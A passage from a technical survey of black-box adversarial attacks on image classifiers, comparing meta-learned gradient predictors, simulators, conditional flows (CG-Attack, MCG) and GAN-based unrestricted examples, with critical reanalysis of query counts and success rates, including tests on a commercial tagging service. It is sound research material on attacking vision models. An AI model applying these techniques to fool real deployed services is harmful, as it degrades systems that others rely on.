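Each derivative takes two queries to measure, so a round of 500 takes 1,000. In untargeted attacks on the tiny-ImageNet ResNet34, Meta Attack averaged 3,268 queries, enough for about three rounds. It measures derivatives only every third iteration, so the average attack changed the image roughly ten times. Measuring 500 derivatives at all ten iterations would have taken about 10,000 queries, and measuring all 12,288 each time would have taken nearly 250,000.

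Du and colleagues also compared the estimated gradients with the true ones on this classifier. In untargeted attacks, the network's predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.356 with the true gradient, while ZOO's estimates had 0.395 and its attacks took 25,344 queries. Accurate finite differences for every pixel value would give a cosine close to 1. ZOO's is much lower, presumably because it measures only some of them. By the earlier formula, an attacker using random directions in 12,288 dimensions would need about 1,560 of them, or over 3,100 queries, to reach a cosine of 0.356 for a single estimate. Meta Attack used about that many queries for the whole attack.

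A network can predict an unseen classifier's gradient well enough to be useful, at least when it has trained on similar classifiers and is fine-tuned on the target classifier. In targeted attacks, though, the cosine was only 0.225, compared with 0.363 for ZOO. One likely reason is that Du and colleagues used the same trained network for targeted and untargeted attacks. It was trained on gradients that lower the true class's score relative to the other classes, and its only input is the image, so only fine-tuning can adapt it to the wrong class the attacker wants.

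### Fewer queries, but more failures

In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta Attack averaged 1,583 queries, about half of AutoZOOM's 3,112. However, it succeeded on only 94% of images, while AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them.

The difference in success was much larger for targeted attacks on tiny-ImageNet. Meta Attack used far fewer queries than AutoZOOM, averaging 12,897 on ResNet34, but it succeeded on only 54% of images on each classifier, compared with AutoZOOM's 87% on VGG19 and 95% on ResNet34. If the averages cover only successful attacks, as is usual, Meta Attack's average leaves out nearly half of the images, probably the harder ones.

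An early version of the paper included a variant that helps explain these failures. The variant still used the network to choose 500 pixel values, but it measured their derivatives on every iteration instead of predicting them. On ResNet34, it succeeded on 84% of targeted attacks with 88,418 queries, while Meta Attack succeeded on 54% with 19,516 (Meta Attack's query counts were higher in this early version). On VGG19, the variant succeeded on 73% and Meta Attack on 54%. Most of the extra failures therefore came from relying on predicted gradients, not from changing only 500 pixel values at a time.

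In the same comparison, the predictions also reduced the number of queries. In untargeted attacks on ResNet34, Meta Attack and the variant both succeeded on 98% of images, but Meta Attack needed 6,866 queries and the variant needed 16,040. ZOO succeeded on every image but needed 25,344.

### What does meta-training contribute?

A network with no prior training can still learn something about the target if the attacker fine-tunes it during the attack. To measure how much prior training adds, Du and colleagues ran the same attack with random starting weights. Across the three datasets, the trained network used about 30% fewer queries on average, its success rate was about 7% higher, and its perturbations were 16% smaller. The query saving from prior training was much smaller than the total saving over ZOO.

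They also compared four starting networks on 1,000 MNIST images. The table gives success rates and mean queries.

| Starting network | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on several classifiers' true gradients | 100%, 1,103 | 100%, 1,971 |
| Trained on gradients estimated by ZOO | 100%, 1,130 | 100%, 2,105 |
| Trained on one classifier's gradients | 100%, 1,899 | 100%, 2,905 |
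| Random weights | 91.2%, 1,721 | 89.5%, 3,040 |

Training on a single classifier did not clearly reduce the number of queries compared with random weights, though it raised the success rate to 100%. A network trained on only one classifier can't separate what is specific to that classifier from what classifiers share. Training on estimated gradients worked almost as well as training on true ones, so the attacker doesn't need the weights of the training classifiers, but would have to query them very heavily to estimate the gradients.

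None of these comparisons separates the effect of meta-learning from that of ordinary training on several classifiers. That would require training two networks on the same data, one by meta-learning with several inner steps and the other by joint training, and comparing the attacks that use them.

The paper's MNIST numbers are inconsistent. The table above comes from the appendix, which presents 1,103 and 1,971 as the results already reported, but the main tables list 749 and 1,299. The early version of the paper listed 1,024 and 1,872, much closer to the appendix numbers, so the appendix experiments may have used an older version of the attack. Comparisons within the appendix should still be sound, but its numbers can't be compared with those in the main tables.

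The trained network seems to carry over between datasets. Du and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to attack tiny-ImageNet classifiers, and one trained on tiny-ImageNet to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. Success rates and perturbation sizes hardly changed, though the attacks took slightly more queries.

### Imitating the target's answers instead

Ma, Chen and Yong (2020) pointed out in *MetaSimulator* that Meta Attack's finite differences use too many queries and that a full gradient map is hard to predict, especially for large images. They trained a network to imitate the target's logits, which for a CIFAR-10 classifier means predicting ten numbers rather than 3,072. Their attack, which they later renamed Simulator Attack, runs Bandits but sends most of its queries to this network instead of the target.

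To get training data, Ma and colleagues ran Bandits against 14 known classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 16 for TinyImageNet, and recorded the queries and answers. Bandits sends queries in pairs, so one task consists of 100 consecutive pairs from an attack on one classifier. The first 50 pairs train a copy of the simulator for 12 steps. The copy's error on the other 50 then determines how the simulator's starting weights change. This matches the situation in an attack, where the simulator learns from early queries and has to answer later ones. The loss is the mean squared error between the simulator's logits $\hat{p}$ and the known classifier's logits $p$ for both images of each pair:

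$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert \hat{p}_{i,1} - p_{i,1} \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{p}_{i,2} - p_{i,2} \rVert^2 \Big)$$

Training one simulator took 72 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

The attack begins with ten warm-up iterations of Bandits, which use 20 queries to the target. The attacker fine-tunes the simulator on the target's outputs. After that, the attacker queries the target only every fifth iteration and queries the simulator in the other four. After each new query pair sent to the target, the attacker fine-tunes the simulator again on the ten most recent pairs.

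Ma and colleagues compared the attack with others under a limit of 10,000 queries. They ran Meta Attack with their own classifiers as training data and measured 125 derivatives at a time instead of 500. P-RGF used one surrogate. The table gives success rates and mean query counts for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, $\ell_2$ | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, $\ell_\infty$ | TinyImageNet, ResNeXt-101, $\ell_\infty$ |
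|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.9%, 159 | 74.2%, 1,235 | 45.3%, 2,104 |
| P-RGF | 100%, 76 | 97.7%, 703 | 83.9%, 1,583 |
| Meta Attack | 98.6%, 1,853 | 92.7%, 2,198 | 33.8%, 4,101 |
| Bandits | 100%, 107 | 99.4%, 611 | 94.1%, 1,737 |
| Simulator Attack | 100%, 48 | 98.1%, 466 | 96.8%, 1,380 |

Meta Attack needed more queries than NES in every column of the table. On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_2$ bound, this is because one measurement of 125 derivatives takes 250 queries, while NES finished its attack in 159 queries on average.

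The bound puts Meta Attack at a disadvantage in this comparison. An $\ell_2$ length of 4.6 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a typical change of about 21 steps on the 0–255 scale at every pixel value. In the early version of Du and colleagues' paper, the average CIFAR-10 perturbation was only 0.33 long, because their attack tries to keep the change small. Under a loose bound, crude gradient estimates are often enough, so careful measurements waste queries. But Meta Attack also did badly under the $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, which other studies commonly use.

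Simulator Attack's savings over Bandits were moderate. It used less than half as many queries on the Wide ResNet under the $\ell_2$ bound, but only 13% to 21% fewer on the three TinyImageNet classifiers under the $\ell_\infty$ bound. The paper's conclusion describes the reduction as several orders of magnitude, but its results show a factor of about two at best on undefended classifiers. P-RGF, which uses a single surrogate and no meta-training, needed fewer queries than Simulator Attack on one CIFAR-10 classifier, a PyramidNet (64 against 92 under the $\ell_2$ bound).

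The simulator was a good substitute for the target in short attacks but a much poorer one in long attacks. Bandits' 107 queries on the Wide ResNet correspond to about 54 iterations. If the simulator's outputs had been as useful as the target's, Simulator Attack would have needed 10 warm-up iterations and about 9 later ones on the target, or 37 queries, but it needed 48. Under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, where attacks take longer, the same calculation predicts about 140 queries, but the attack needed 466.

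Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 showed a similar weakness. When the simulator replaced the target classifier in four of every five iterations, the attack used up to 23% fewer queries than Bandits under the $\ell_2$ bound, but on two of the four classifiers the reduction was 4% or less. Its success rate was up to 4 percentage points lower than Bandits'. But on TinyImageNet, it succeeded in 84.9% of targeted attacks against one ResNeXt-101 with 2,558 queries, while Bandits succeeded in 72.2% with 3,550.

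Ma and colleagues also ran the comparison that Du and colleagues' paper lacks. They replaced the simulator with a network trained on the same data without meta-learning, and with an untrained one. These are the results on the PyramidNet:

| Attack | Mean queries | Largest number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator Attack, untrained network | 105 | 1,470 |
| Simulator Attack, ordinary training | 102 | 1,374 |
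| Simulator Attack, meta-training | 92 | 834 |

Attacks using the meta-trained, ordinarily trained and untrained networks all succeeded on every image, with a median of 52 queries. Meta-training reduced the mean number of queries by 10% compared with ordinary training, which reduced it by only 3% compared with no training. The benefit was mostly on the hardest images.

Bandits alone averaged 151 queries on this classifier. An untrained network, fine-tuned during the attack, reduced that to 105, so about three-quarters of the total saving needed no learned prior. Some of that saving may not need a simulator either. Bandits carries its gradient estimate from step to step, and an attacker could take several steps along the same estimate before querying the target again, but the ablation doesn't include that version.

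### Learning how to search

Other attacks meta-learn something besides gradients or scores. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) treats the attack on each image as a task and trains a generator of perturbations. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) meta-trains the settings of Square Attack.

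Square Attack adds a coloured square at a random position and keeps it if the loss improves. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed, hand-designed schedule. Yatsura and colleagues replaced the schedule with a small network that sets the size of the next square based on how much of the query budget the attack has used and how often recent squares have helped. If few have helped, for instance, the network can switch to smaller ones. Another small network sets the colour, while the position stays random.

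Both networks learned from the gradients of a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. They were trained to make each square increase the classifier's loss as much as possible immediately, because differentiating through thousands of search steps would give very noisy results. During an attack, the networks need only the scores that Square Attack already receives.

The learned version improved the attack's results over the hand-designed ones by up to 5.6% on other CIFAR-10 classifiers and up to 20% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, measured by the classifiers' accuracy under attack. It carried over to ImageNet without training on ImageNet images. This transfer is less surprising than it would be for a gradient predictor, because neither input to the size network depends on the image's content. The prior describes how a search usually progresses, which may vary less between classifiers than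 their gradients do.

### Reinforcement learning on one image at a time

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) proposed RIBA, an attack that uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward. The attacker trains a new agent for each image and discards it once the attack succeeds, so RIBA learns nothing from one image to the next.

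The agent consists of an actor and a critic. The actor is a normal distribution over perturbations, like NATTACK's, except that each of its 3,072 entries has its own adjustable width as well as its own mean. The critic is a network with one hidden layer of six units that predicts how well a perturbation will work. The reward is the negative margin loss, computed on log probabilities.

After every query, the attacker updates the critic 40 times on the answers collected so far and the actor 120 times on the critic's predictions, without making further queries. The critic therefore serves the same purpose as Ma and colleagues' simulator, but it starts from random weights and only has to predict one number for one image.

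Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack, and both succeeded on at least 99% of images. The perturbation bound was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

| Target | RIBA, mean and median queries | Square Attack, mean and median queries |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 107, 50 | 147, 67 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 239, 66 | 221, 31 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 311, 79 | 204, 102 |

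RIBA used about a quarter fewer queries than Square Attack on CIFAR-10, but its mean query count was higher on both ImageNet classifiers. Square Attack had a lower median on Inception-v3, probably because its starting pattern of stripes suits convolutional networks. On the hardest 5% of images for that classifier, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779.

For comparison, Simulator Attack averaged 248 to 779 queries on four CIFAR-10 classifiers under the same bound, so an attack can reach low query counts without learning from other classifiers. The classifiers were different, so the comparison doesn't establish which attack is better.

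RIBA carries only its settings from one image to the next. Krone and colleagues tuned these on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the classifier on which RIBA compares best with Square Attack, and their choices made a large difference. In a test on 200 images, using plain probabilities instead of their logarithms in the reward raised the average number of queries from 107 to 579. Unlike RIBA, two earlier attacks, RLAB and QTRL, train an agent before the attack. Krone and colleagues left such attacks out of their comparison, so their results don't show whether training an agent on other images would save more queries.

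## How can a learned prior be corrected when the target differs from the surrogates?

TREMBA, Meta Attack and Simulator Attack all learn their priors from surrogates, so these priors suit the target only to the extent that the surrogates resemble it. Djilani and colleagues measured this resemblance as the average cosine similarity between a surrogate's gradient and the target's over 1,000 ImageNet images. A real attacker can't make this measurement because it requires the target's gradient. But the attacker can observe the target's outputs for queries, and two later attacks, CG-Attack and MCG, use those outputs to adjust the prior itself.

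### What goes wrong when the surrogates differ

A difference in architecture between the surrogate and the target can be enough to make a learned prior much less effective. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, the 2023 paper that introduced MCG, Yin, Zhang and colleagues retrained TREMBA with a single surrogate, a ResNet-50, and attacked other ImageNet classifiers with up to 10,000 queries per image. Its targeted attacks succeeded on 91.1% of images against VGG-16 but only 13.3% against Inception-v3. AdvFlow, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on about 82% of images against each of these targets, so Inception-v3 wasn't unusually hard to attack.

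The training images matter too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* says a drawback of transfer attacks is that the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's. In a closed-set attack, such as TREMBA's attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attacker can train surrogates on the target's dataset. In an open-set attack, the attacker doesn't know the dataset. A typical target is a commercial tagging service that recognizes thousands of everyday objects and keeps its training data private.

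An open-set target may also use different class labels. A surrogate trained only on animals has no score for "harpsichord", so the attacker can't compute a margin loss for that class or its gradient. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *DifAttack++* that this is why attacks guided by surrogate gradients degrade in open-set conditions. One way around the problem is to perturb a surrogate's internal features as well as its class scores. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) reports that a transfer attack of this kind still outperformed other transfer attacks when the surrogate and target shared no training data.

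The harm from a wrong prior depends on how the attacker uses it. A plain transfer attack fails. *Guessing Smart* (2018) proposes using the surrogate's gradient only to bias the random sampling of an attack that would work without it, so a poor surrogate slows the attack down instead of making it fail. CG-Attack relies on its surrogates much more heavily, but allows part of what it learned from them to be revised.

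### Keeping the mapping and relearning its input

Feng and colleagues posted CG-Attack in 2020 and published it in 2022. Its prior is a conditional normalizing flow $g_{x,\phi}$, which takes the clean image $x$ as an extra input and turns random numbers into a perturbation:

$$\delta = g_{x,\phi}(z), \qquad z = \mu + \sigma \odot u$$

Here $u$ is standard normal noise, $\phi$ is the network's weights, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and width of each latent number. This flow models the perturbations that are likely to fool a classifier on a given photograph, whereas AdvFlow's models the photographs themselves.

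Feng and colleagues assume that when two classifiers need different perturbations for the same image, nearly all of the difference lies in $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the two classifiers can share the mapping $\phi$. The attacker therefore learns $\phi$ from surrogates and keeps it fixed, but relearns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from queries for each image. On CIFAR-10, this means adjusting 6,144 numbers.

Feng and colleagues tested the assumption by training one flow on a target and another on three surrogates. The divergence between the two flows' distributions was 48 to 91, depending on the target, and rose to between 225 and 387 when they added noise of up to 1% to the flow's weights. The flows were therefore similar, at least in a closed-set test on CIFAR-10, but classifiers trained on other data might well need different mappings.

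### Training the flow without finished attacks

Training this flow on examples, as AdvFlow's is trained on photographs, would mean running a complete attack for each one. Feng and colleagues instead defined the distribution they wanted in terms of the surrogates' loss:

$$P_E(\delta \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\lambda L(\delta, x)\big)}{\int_{\lVert \delta' \rVert \le \epsilon} \exp\big(-\lambda L(\delta', x)\big)\, d\delta'}$$

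This is an energy-based model, in which a perturbation's probability density falls exponentially as its energy, $\lambda L$, rises. $L$ is the margin loss, cut off at zero and averaged over the surrogates. Perturbations outside the bound have zero density, and all those within it that fool every surrogate share the highest density. With $\lambda = 20$, the value for CIFAR-10, a perturbation with $L = 0.1$ has $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of that density. With $\lambda = 50$, the value for ImageNet, it has 0.7%.

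Training brings the flow's distribution $P_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for $\phi$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together, close to $P_E$ by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(P_E \,\Vert\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P_E}\left[\log \frac{P_E(\delta \mid x)}{P_\theta(\delta \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is large when the flow's density is low where $P_E$ is high, so it penalizes a flow that misses some of the successful perturbations.

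The average is defined over samples from $P_E$, which are mostly finished adversarial perturbations. Feng and colleagues instead draw random perturbations from the flow, 32 at a time, and weight each by $\exp(-\lambda L)/P_\theta$ to correct for sampling from the flow rather than from $P_E$. The integral in the definition of $P_E$ is too hard to compute, but it is constant for any one image, so leaving it out changes the length of the training step and not its direction.

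### The update during an attack

The attack starts from the mean $\mu$ that the flow learned on the surrogates. It then uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the spread of its samples as well as their mean. In each round the attacker

1. draws 20 latent points $z_i$ and turns each into a perturbation with the fixed mapping
2. queries the target with each perturbed image, and stops if one succeeds
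3. ranks the points by loss and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best ten
4. adjusts the widths.

Writing $z_{i:20}$ for the point with the $i$-th lowest loss, step 3 is

$$\mu \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\, z_{i:20}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i = 1$$

(The published formula averages perturbations, but the mean belongs to the latent space, so the points must be latent ones.) For the widths, the attacker keeps a running total $p$ of the mean's recent moves, scaled so that random moves would give it the length of a typical noise vector $u$, and multiplies the overall width by

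$$\exp\left(\frac{c}{d}\left(\frac{\lVert p \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert u \rVert} - 1\right)\right)$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants. If successive moves point the same way, $p$ is longer than chance would make it and the search widens. If they cancel out, it narrows. CMA-ES also adapts each latent number's own variance.

A one-dimensional example illustrates how much correcting the prior can help. Suppose the prior learned from the surrogates is a normal distribution over $z$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the target is fooled only when $z$ exceeds 3. An attacker who keeps sampling from this prior succeeds on 0.13% of draws, so 60 queries give an 8% chance of at least one success. Now suppose the loss falls as $z$ approaches 3, and the attacker draws 20 points per round and moves the mean to the unweighted average of the best ten. The best half of a normal sample averages about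 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the mean moves to about 0.8 after one round and 1.6 after two. Even if the standard deviation stays at 1, three rounds (60 queries) give an 86% chance of at least one success.

For ImageNet, the flow works only with the lowest frequencies, which are 1/64 as numerous as the pixel values, and an inverse transform enlarges the result to full size. Without this reduction, untargeted attacks succeeded on 61% to 73% of images instead of 97% to 100%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, halving the resolution lowered the success rate from about 100% to between 82% and 87%.

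### How well does the correction hold up on CIFAR-10?

Feng and colleagues attacked each of four CIFAR-10 classifiers (a ResNet, a DenseNet, a VGG and a PyramidNet), using the other three as surrogates. The perturbation bound was 0.03125 and the query limit was 10,000. They also tested two open-set versions, one where surrogates and targets learned the same ten classes from different halves of the images, and one where they learned separate sets of five classes.

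The table covers untargeted attacks. Each cell gives the average success rate over the four targets, the average of their mean query counts, and the range of their median query counts. Query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Closed-set | Open-set, same classes | Open-set, different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 100.0%, 53, 1 | 99.3%, 100, 1–41 | 98.7%, 121, 21 |
| TREMBA | 96.1%, 114, 39–66 | 93.0%, 184, 73–142 | 92.8%, 190, 71–161 |
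| NATTACK | 99.7%, 792, 548–736 | 99.2%, 676, 205–318 | 98.9%, 730, 335–705 |
| AdvFlow | 98.8%, 951, 562–862 | 95.5%, 1,020, 411–841 | 94.1%, 1,016, 473–806 |
| SignHunter | 97.7%, 189, 47–119 | 99.7%, 162, 41–84 | 99.5%, 149, 41–69 |

CG-Attack had the lowest mean query count in every column. In the closed-set test its median was one query, so for most images the flow's first perturbation fooled the target and the prior needed no correction.

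Training CG-Attack's prior on different images and labels lowered the success rate by about one percentage point but more than doubled the mean number of queries. Feng and colleagues conclude that these differences don't significantly degrade the prior, which is fair for the success rate but not for the query count. SignHunter, which has no learned prior, needed fewer queries in the open-set tests than in the closed-set one, presumably because classifiers trained on half the data are easier to fool. It needed 3.6 times as many queries as CG-Attack in the closed-set test, but only 1.6 times as many when the training images differed and 1.2 times as many when the classes differed.

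P-RGF, which uses surrogate gradients directly, still succeeded on 91% to 94% of attacks on each of the four targets with different classes. It averaged 155 queries there, compared with 136 in the closed-set test and 169 with different images. The argument from missing class labels would lead us to expect a much lower success rate.

In closed-set targeted attacks with "airplane" as the target class, CG-Attack averaged 651 to 861 queries and succeeded on at least 98.8% of images, while TREMBA averaged 1,082 to 1,332 queries and succeeded on 91.2% to 98.1%. None of the open-set tests was targeted. The training loss for a targeted attack includes the target class's score, so surrogates that lack that class can't be used to train the flow in the usual way.

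### ImageNet, defended targets and a real service

The ranking was similar for untargeted closed-set attacks on ten ImageNet classes with a perturbation bound of 0.05. Averaged over four target models, CG-Attack used 140 queries, TREMBA 262, SignHunter 274, AdvFlow 839 and NATTACK 1,157. Median query counts ranged from 1 to 21 for CG-Attack and from 81 to 131 for TREMBA, and both methods succeeded on at least 96% of images.

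The prior helped much less in targeted ImageNet attacks. With "tow truck" as the target label, CG-Attack averaged 3,907 queries and SignHunter 4,284. With "saxophone", the gap in queries was only 4%. SignHunter succeeded slightly more often on every target.

In open-set ImageNet attacks with the same classes but different images, CG-Attack averaged 160 queries, SignHunter 227, TREMBA 300, AdvFlow 941 and NATTACK 986. With different classes, CG-Attack averaged 188, SignHunter 212, NATTACK 765 and AdvFlow 1,012, although CG-Attack needed more queries than SignHunter on GoogLeNet (246 against 164). TREMBA's published results for the different-class test can't be used because they are all identical to its results in the CIFAR-10 table, probably through a copying error.

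Surrogates can also differ from the target in how they were trained. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, CG-Attack with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 58.5% of images with an average of 790 queries. Using a defended surrogate raised the success rate to 64.3% and cut the average to 606 queries. TREMBA with a defended surrogate did worse (56.2% and 1,242 queries) than CG-Attack with ordinary ones. SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, succeeded almost as often as CG-Attack with ordinary surrogates and used only about 25% more queries, so the mismatched prior helped only modestly.

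The most realistic open-set test used Imagga, a commercial tagging service, with 20 images and at most 500 queries per image. An attack succeeded if it removed the original top three labels from the service's list.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 85% | 76 | 21 |
| SimBA | 70% | 155 | 96 |
| TREMBA | 65% | 87 | 51 |
| NATTACK | 50% | 147 | 61 |
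| AdvFlow | 35% | 369 | 143 |

CG-Attack's lead over SimBA is three images, too few to tell which is better. When Yin and colleagues later repeated the test on 100 images, CG-Attack succeeded on 74% and SimBA on 45%, which is better evidence that the lead is real.

### Is partial transfer the reason?

Feng and colleagues used the closed-set CIFAR-10 classifiers to test transferring only part of the flow. The table gives ranges over the four targets.

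| What the attacker adjusts | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full transfer) | 74.9–92.1% | one query allowed |
| Mean and widths | 99.9–100% | 30–82 |
| Mean, widths and first layer of the flow | 97.2–99.5% | 108–134 |
| Everything | 82.4–87.5% | 386–528 |

Success rises from about 84% without correction to 100% with it in the first two rows, but the comparison isn't equal. The full-transfer figures match a separate test in which Feng and colleagues drew one perturbation per image, while the other rows allow up to 10,000 queries. A fair control would keep drawing from the uncorrected flow up to the same limit. This would succeed more often than a single draw, so without that control we can't tell how much of the gain comes from moving the mean and how much from making more attempts.

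The lower rows share a query limit, and in them adjusting less of the flow worked better. This is probably because the adjustment involved discarding trained weights, not because fine-tuning harms a good flow. The transferred flow fools at least 74.9% of images at the first query, so any attack that started from it would have a median of 1 query. When the attacker also adjusted the first layer, the medians were 41 to 81, so the adjusted layers must have started from something other than their trained weights.

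The choice of update rule mattered little. Replacing CMA-ES with NES raised the average over the four targets from 53 to 72 queries.

Liu and colleagues argue that a latent space that produces only perturbations is tied to the dataset it came from, and that one that can also reconstruct images should transfer better. The CIFAR-10 table gives this some support, since AdvFlow's image model lost only 7% of its efficiency when the classes changed, though it still needed eight times as many queries as CG-Attack. To combine transferability with query efficiency, Liu and colleagues train autoencoders to split an image's code into a part that controls whether the image fools a classifier and a part that controls how it looks. They do this by swapping the parts between clean images and adversarial versions made on surrogates. During an attack, NES updates only the adversarial part.

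### MCG: a better starting point for other attacks

MCG (meta conditional generator) also uses a conditional flow, but as a starting point for other attacks. Yin and colleagues train the generator with Reptile, treating the attack on each image as one task. The tasks cover many images but only one surrogate per dataset, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so the generator can learn what is shared across images but not across classifiers. Before the meta-training, they fit the generator to finished white-box attacks on the surrogate, which requires computation that CG-Attack avoids.

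The target's answers reach the generator indirectly, since the attacker can't compute gradients through the target. For each new image, the attacker

- fine-tunes the surrogate's last three layers to match the target's recorded answers, both to earlier images and to the new clean image
- fine-tunes the generator on the new image against this updated surrogate
- passes a perturbation from the generator, or its whole distribution, to another attack as a starting point.

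The clean image costs one query, which the reported counts apparently leave out, because many of the medians are exactly 1.

Yin and colleagues combined MCG with six attacks. The table shows the mean number of queries for untargeted attacks with and without MCG, averaged over four target models. In the CIFAR-100 column, the surrogate was trained on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the surrogate and target were each trained on five ImageNet classes, with no classes in common.

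| Attack | CIFAR-10, closed-set | ImageNet, closed-set | CIFAR-100, open-set | ImageNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 457 → 180 | 1,779 → 982 | 2,005 → 886 | 3,944 → 3,446 |
| CG-Attack | 233 → 141 | 256 → 171 | 284 → 185 | 529 → 507 |
| SimBA | 444 → 169 | 579 → 108 | 261 → 169 | 2,585 → 1,221 |
| SignHunter | 183 → 82 | 106 → 51 | 119 → 89 | 205 → 200 |
| Square Attack | 249 → 44 | 126 → 60 | 154 → 75 | 350 → 297 |
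| Meta Attack | 673 → 143 | 3,209 → 1,726 | 561 → 305 | 5,162 → 4,473 |

MCG greatly reduces the number of queries for every attack in the closed-set setting, and most of that reduction remains on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet with different classes, the reduction nearly disappears for every attack except SimBA, whose success rate also rose from 21–53% to 35–60%. SignHunter needed 2% fewer queries on average with MCG, but it needed more on one of the four targets (161 with MCG, 142 without). Without any prior, SignHunter used fewer queries there than the other five attacks did with MCG.

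The results for CG-Attack alone in the last column cast the most doubt on whether a learned prior can be corrected, because changing the mean and widths wasn't enough to make up for a poor mapping. It succeeded on only 36% to 64% of images, against 97% to 99.7% in Feng and colleagues' ImageNet test with different classes. Square Attack succeeded on all of them. Yin and colleagues used one surrogate where Feng and colleagues used three, and they used different classes, either of which might explain the gap. The successful attacks took about 530 queries on average of the 10,000 allowed, so CG-Attack tended to succeed early or not at all.

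A surrogate trained on all of ImageNet was more useful. With it, MCG cut Square Attack's mean query count from 219 to 157 and SignHunter's from 244 to 194 on classifiers trained on ten classes from OpenImage, another photo collection. It also raised CG-Attack's success rate from 62–67% to 73–83%.

MCG helped less in two other situations. In targeted closed-set attacks on ImageNet, it reduced Square Attack's queries by 26% and SignHunter's by 22%, but CG-Attack's by only 1%. Against two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, it reduced Square Attack's queries by 8% and 17%. SignHunter's mean query count fell by 2% on one and rose by 14% on the other.

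On Imagga, with 100 images and a limit of 500 queries, MCG improved every attack:

| Attack | Success rate without → with MCG | Mean queries without → with MCG |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 44% → 67% | 35 → 9 |
| CG-Attack | 74% → 81% | 34 → 21 |
| SimBA | 45% → 57% | 94 → 46 |
| SignHunter | 51% → 82% | 45 → 20 |
| Square Attack | 49% → 69% | 51 → 14 |
| Meta Attack | 16% → 61% | 230 → 101 |

The pictures came from ImageNet, so the surrogate had been trained on their classes, although Imagga's training data was unknown. An attacker might gain less with pictures that are less like the surrogate's training data.

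To test how much of MCG's benefit comes from the target model's outputs, Yin and colleagues removed parts of the method in closed-set attacks on ImageNet. They measured how often the first query succeeded and the mean number of queries used by the Square Attack that followed. Square Attack alone averaged 73 queries on ResNet-18 and 83 on VGG-16.

| Starting point for Square Attack | ResNet-18: first query, mean | VGG-16: first query, mean |
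|---|---|---|
| Flow fitted to finished attacks only | 35.2%, 49 | 46.1%, 39 |
| MCG, surrogate left unchanged | 57.9%, 35 | 70.4%, 30 |
| MCG, surrogate fine-tuned on the target's answers | 60.1%, 32 | 71.3%, 25 |

Fine-tuning on the target's outputs added one or two percentage points to first-query success and accounted for about 9% of the queries saved, with the rest coming from training on the surrogate. Fine-tuning could matter more when the surrogate is a poor match for the target, but Yin and colleagues didn't run this comparison in an open-set attack.

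## Does searching inside a GAN or diffusion model save queries?

CG-Attack, MCG and most earlier attacks had to keep perturbations within a bound. An unrestricted adversarial example only has to look natural. The attacker may change colours, textures or facial features by any amount, as long as a person would still give the image its original label.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) introduced such examples and found them by searching the latent space of a GAN (generative adversarial network), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. *AT-GAN* (2019) writes out the objective, for a generator $G$, a latent code $z$ with $m$ entries and an intended class $y$:

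$$\min_z \; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log C\big(y \mid G(z,y)\big) - \max_{j \neq y} \log f\big(j \mid G(z,y)\big)$$

The first term keeps the code near a random starting point $z^0$. The second rewards images that an extra classifier $C$ still assigns to class $y$, and the third rewards images that the target $f$ assigns to another class. The result is a new picture, whereas most of the later attacks in this section start from an existing photograph.

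### What replaces the perturbation bound?

Misclassification alone means little when an attack has no bound, because an attacker could replace a picture of a bagel with a picture of a pretzel and "succeed" at the first query. An unbounded attack's query count is therefore informative only alongside a measure of the images, and it can't be compared directly with the counts for bounded attacks.

People are the obvious judges, since the extra classifier can accept an image that doesn't look realistic to a person, as *AT-GAN* points out. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images made with a GAN, and the majority vote matched the true label 99.2% of the time.

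The black-box attacks below rely on automatic measures instead. The most common is FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares two sets of images. A standard classifier turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means $m_1, m_2$ and covariance matrices $C_1, C_2$ of the features in the two sets:

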